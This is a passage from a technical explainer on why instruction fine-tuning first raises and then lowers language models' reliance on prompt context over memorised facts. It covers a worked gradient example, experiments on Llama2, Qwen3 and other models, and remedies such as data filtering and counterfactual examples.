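Suppose we have one example of each kind. A context token adds 3 to the logit of its own answer, the subject of the redundant example adds 8 to the logit of the stored answer, and 99 other answers have a logit of zero. To keep the calculation short, we count only the two shared directions, so a single number $a$ describes attention in both examples.

The model gives the correct answer probability $p_1$ in the prompt-dependent example and $p_2$ in the redundant one. If we leave out the common factor $a(1-a)$, the prompt-dependent example pushes attention towards the context with strength $3(1-p_1)$, and the redundant example pushes it towards the subject with strength $5(1-p_2)$. With a learning rate of 6, the first two steps go as follows.

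| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the context | 50% | 90% | 82% |
| Correct answer, prompt-dependent example | 4% | 13% | 11% |
| Correct answer, redundant example | 71% | 26% | 33% |
| Push towards the context | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Push towards the subject | 1.4 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Preference for the prompt over a conflicting stored fact | 8% | 86% | 74% |

In the first step, the prompt-dependent example has by far the larger error, so it contributes most of the gradient and attention shifts toward the context. This shift makes the prediction on the redundant example worse, because the model now uses less of a stored answer that was more reliable than copying. The redundant example therefore contributes most of the gradient in the second step, and attention shifts back away from the context.

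Goyal and colleagues explain the turn differently. They say the loss on prompt-dependent examples falls, and redundant examples then dominate training because memory can still reduce their loss. The theorem doesn't quite fit that explanation. Its conditions imply that the context token alone gives the right answer a probability of less than one half, so the error on prompt-dependent examples always stays large. In the table, that error falls only from 96 to 87 per cent, while the error on the redundant example rises from 29 to 74 per cent.

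A model that copied perfectly from the prompt would have no error left on either kind of example, so further fine-tuning would not make it use the prompt less. This matches Chan and colleagues' claim that memory replaces copying only where memory is more accurate.

The reversal in the table also needs a large step. With very small steps, attention would rise to 72 per cent, where the two pushes cancel, and stay there. For attention to decline gradually, something else must change, and Goyal and colleagues prove a result that could explain how. When the value matrix is trained too, a training step on a prompt-dependent example begins to store its answer, which makes the example more like a redundant one. If the subject of that example came to add 2 to the correct logit, the balance point would drop from 72 to 38 per cent. Training the value matrix could also improve copying, which would raise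 the balance point.

When nearly all the attention is on the context, the two examples have the same error, and their pushes are in the ratio 3 to 5. In this simplified model, attention therefore never moves back away from the context if prompt-dependent examples outnumber redundant ones by more than five to three. The theorem also covers mixtures of the two, but its reversal depends on attention to individual tokens, which the simplified model leaves out.

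### The rise and fall in language models

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on general collections of instructions and answers. Every 50 steps, they tested the models on passages that contradict well-known facts, such as one in which Iraq invades Qatar in 1990. On 400 such questions, the share of Llama2-7B's answers that followed the passage rose from 40 to almost 90 per cent early in training, then gradually declined. On prompts that asked for a famous saying to end with a different word, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from 40 to 70 per cent before falling. The average score on four ordinary benchmarks kept improving during the decline. Telling the model to answer only from the passage did not prevent the decline.

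The researchers then changed the training data to find the cause of the decline. To check whether new facts learned in fine-tuning were responsible, they removed every example that mentioned a country or capital, but the decline persisted on questions about capitals. It also persisted when they kept only examples that came with a passage or other context.

Next, they removed the quarter of the examples whose answers the model could best predict without the context, and this time there was hardly any decline. The same filter worked on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every answer appears word for word in the passage. These filtering experiments are the best evidence for the theory because they link the decline to redundant examples specifically. Average attention to the context in Llama2-7B also rose and fell, but Goyal and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from this, since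 information from the context spreads to other tokens in a deep network.

*On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports a related loss when the prompt and the model's memory don't conflict. Models had to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters did this almost perfectly before instruction tuning, but most of the released instruction-tuned versions did worse.

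Much of the drop in recall disappeared when the researchers left out the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recalled 92.1 per cent of the keywords with the template and 95.8 per cent without it. The fine-tuned models had therefore kept much of their ability to retrieve text from the prompt, but used it less when the template was present.

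With the template in place, the attention head that normally attended most to the user's text also attended to it less. When Wang and colleagues manually increased this attention, recall in the 13-billion-parameter model rose to 93.8 per cent, recovering a little under half of the drop, so the shift in attention is probably part of the cause. They suspected that training on examples answerable from memory had caused this bias, but comparing released models can't show which training examples were responsible.

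### Gradient in attention and feed-forward layers

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) later studied where in the network the gradient goes when the training prompts contain useful information. In *Information Abundance Paradox* (also known as *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*), they fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Eight documents preceded each question, and none, four or all eight came from the question's own field.

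Models trained with more relevant documents answered better when the test prompt contained helpful ones. But they did worse without any documents, and they more often gave a wrong answer when documents supported it. Every training prompt had eight documents, so the effect comes from what the documents contained rather than how many there were.

To see which layers were learning, the researchers divided the average gradient norm in the feed-forward layers by the average in the attention layers. Fine-tuning with eight relevant documents gave a lower ratio than fine-tuning on the questions alone, and the difference was statistically significant in 19 of 20 combinations of model and field. The ratio also fell with longer context windows in models of 20 to 750 million parameters that they trained from scratch on books.

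This may be because, as the one-layer theories suggest, less error remains to drive memorising once attention can find the answer in the prompt. The ratio is only indirect evidence for this. The questions-only baseline had much shorter prompts, so relevance was not the only difference. Also, with optimisers like Adam, a larger share of the gradient does not necessarily mean a larger share of the learning.

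Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this more directly by fine-tuning three of the smaller models with eight relevant documents per question, updating either only the feed-forward layers or only the attention layers. Updating the feed-forward layers gave better accuracy without documents and made the models harder to mislead, while updating the attention layers gave better accuracy with helpful documents and made the models easier to mislead. This is causal evidence that the two types of layer play different roles in fine-tuning, at least in these models.

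Uzunoglu and colleagues found that context in the training data raised reliance on the prompt, while in Goyal and colleagues' experiments it did not stop that reliance from falling. These results are compatible because Uzunoglu and colleagues compare finished models that trained on different data, whereas Goyal and colleagues follow one model through training. In one of Goyal and colleagues' runs, the share of conflicts in which Llama2-7B followed the prompt rose from 30 per cent before fine-tuning to a peak of 60 per cent, then fell to about 35 per cent, still slightly above where it started.

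### Remedies and their costs

The remedy implied by Ghosal and colleagues' work is to fine-tune on well-known facts, which does not seem to reduce recall. On history questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Llama-2-7B scored 61.4 per cent after fine-tuning on the questions it found most familiar, 58.8 per cent after using them all, and 55.6 per cent after using the least familiar. Fine-tuning on a random half of PopQA or EntityQuestions gave only slightly worse results than using the well-known half, so a moderate share of well-known facts may be enough. Ghosal and colleagues also suggest teaching well-known facts first and obscure ones afterwards, but did not test this.

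The same data could make a model worse at using new information in the prompt. Goyal and colleagues prove that adding a question about a memorised fact to the fine-tuning data, without context, pushes attention further towards subjects. Although this helps when the answer is in the weights, it hurts when a passage in the prompt contradicts them. Ghosal and colleagues did not test their models on such passages, so the size of this harm is unknown.

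Filtering out redundant examples keeps the model using its prompt, but it lowered scores on the ordinary benchmarks. It also requires data that separates the context from the question, which many instruction datasets don't do.

Another remedy is to add examples whose context contradicts a stored fact, such as a passage in which Chiang Mai is the capital of Thailand. In the two-example calculation, these push attention towards the context even when the model has stored an answer for the subject. Goyal and colleagues enlarged the Alpaca instruction dataset by 10 per cent with such examples. The model then followed altered biographies much more often, but was no better at changing the endings of famous sayings.

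The added data also reduced accuracy on SQuAD from 76 to 62 per cent. SQuAD's answers are in the passages, so a model that had only learned to rely more on the passage should not have lost accuracy. It may have learned to avoid answers that matched the true facts it had stored. Adding only 1 per cent of such data to a larger collection avoided this loss but barely slowed the decline in the use of the prompt. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) nevertheless includes contradictory examples in its training method for models that answer from retrieved documents.

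Goyal and colleagues also tried updating only the query and key matrices, which set the attention scores, so that the value matrices could not store new facts. The model followed contradictory passages about world events more often, but it did not improve on biographies or sayings, and its performance on ordinary benchmarks could drop.

Training mainly on prompts that contain the answer has larger side effects. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on such data made its answers more faithful to the prompt but cut its instruction-following score by 37.9 per cent. Shorter answers explain only part of the drop, since the score still fell by 22 per cent among answers of similar length.

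Recall of stored facts suffers too. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues report that models tuned with context store and use less knowledge in their weights. Consistent with this, Uzunoglu and colleagues measured lower accuracy without documents. Updating only the feed-forward layers reduced that loss, but also reduced the benefit of helpful documents. In the models trained on books, accuracy on questions without supporting text peaked at a context window of about 2,048 tokens and fell at longer ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that a longer context never increases the minimum amount of task information the weights must hold to reach a given error. A model with a longer context may therefore need to store less, but the proof doesn't show that gradient descent will make it do so.

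Wang and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by labelling fine-tuning examples instead of removing them. They changed the data because increasing attention to the user's text after training had slightly reduced accuracy on questions that also required arithmetic, from 46.2 to 45.8 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter model. They used a reference model to score each training answer by its attention to the user's text, and added a special token to the instruction when the score was high.

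The model could then learn to read the prompt closely only when the token was present. In tests on three pretrained models, this improved performance on tasks that depend on the prompt and left general performance about the same. The method works only if a person or another system decides in advance when the prompt should take precedence over memory, and adds the token in those cases.
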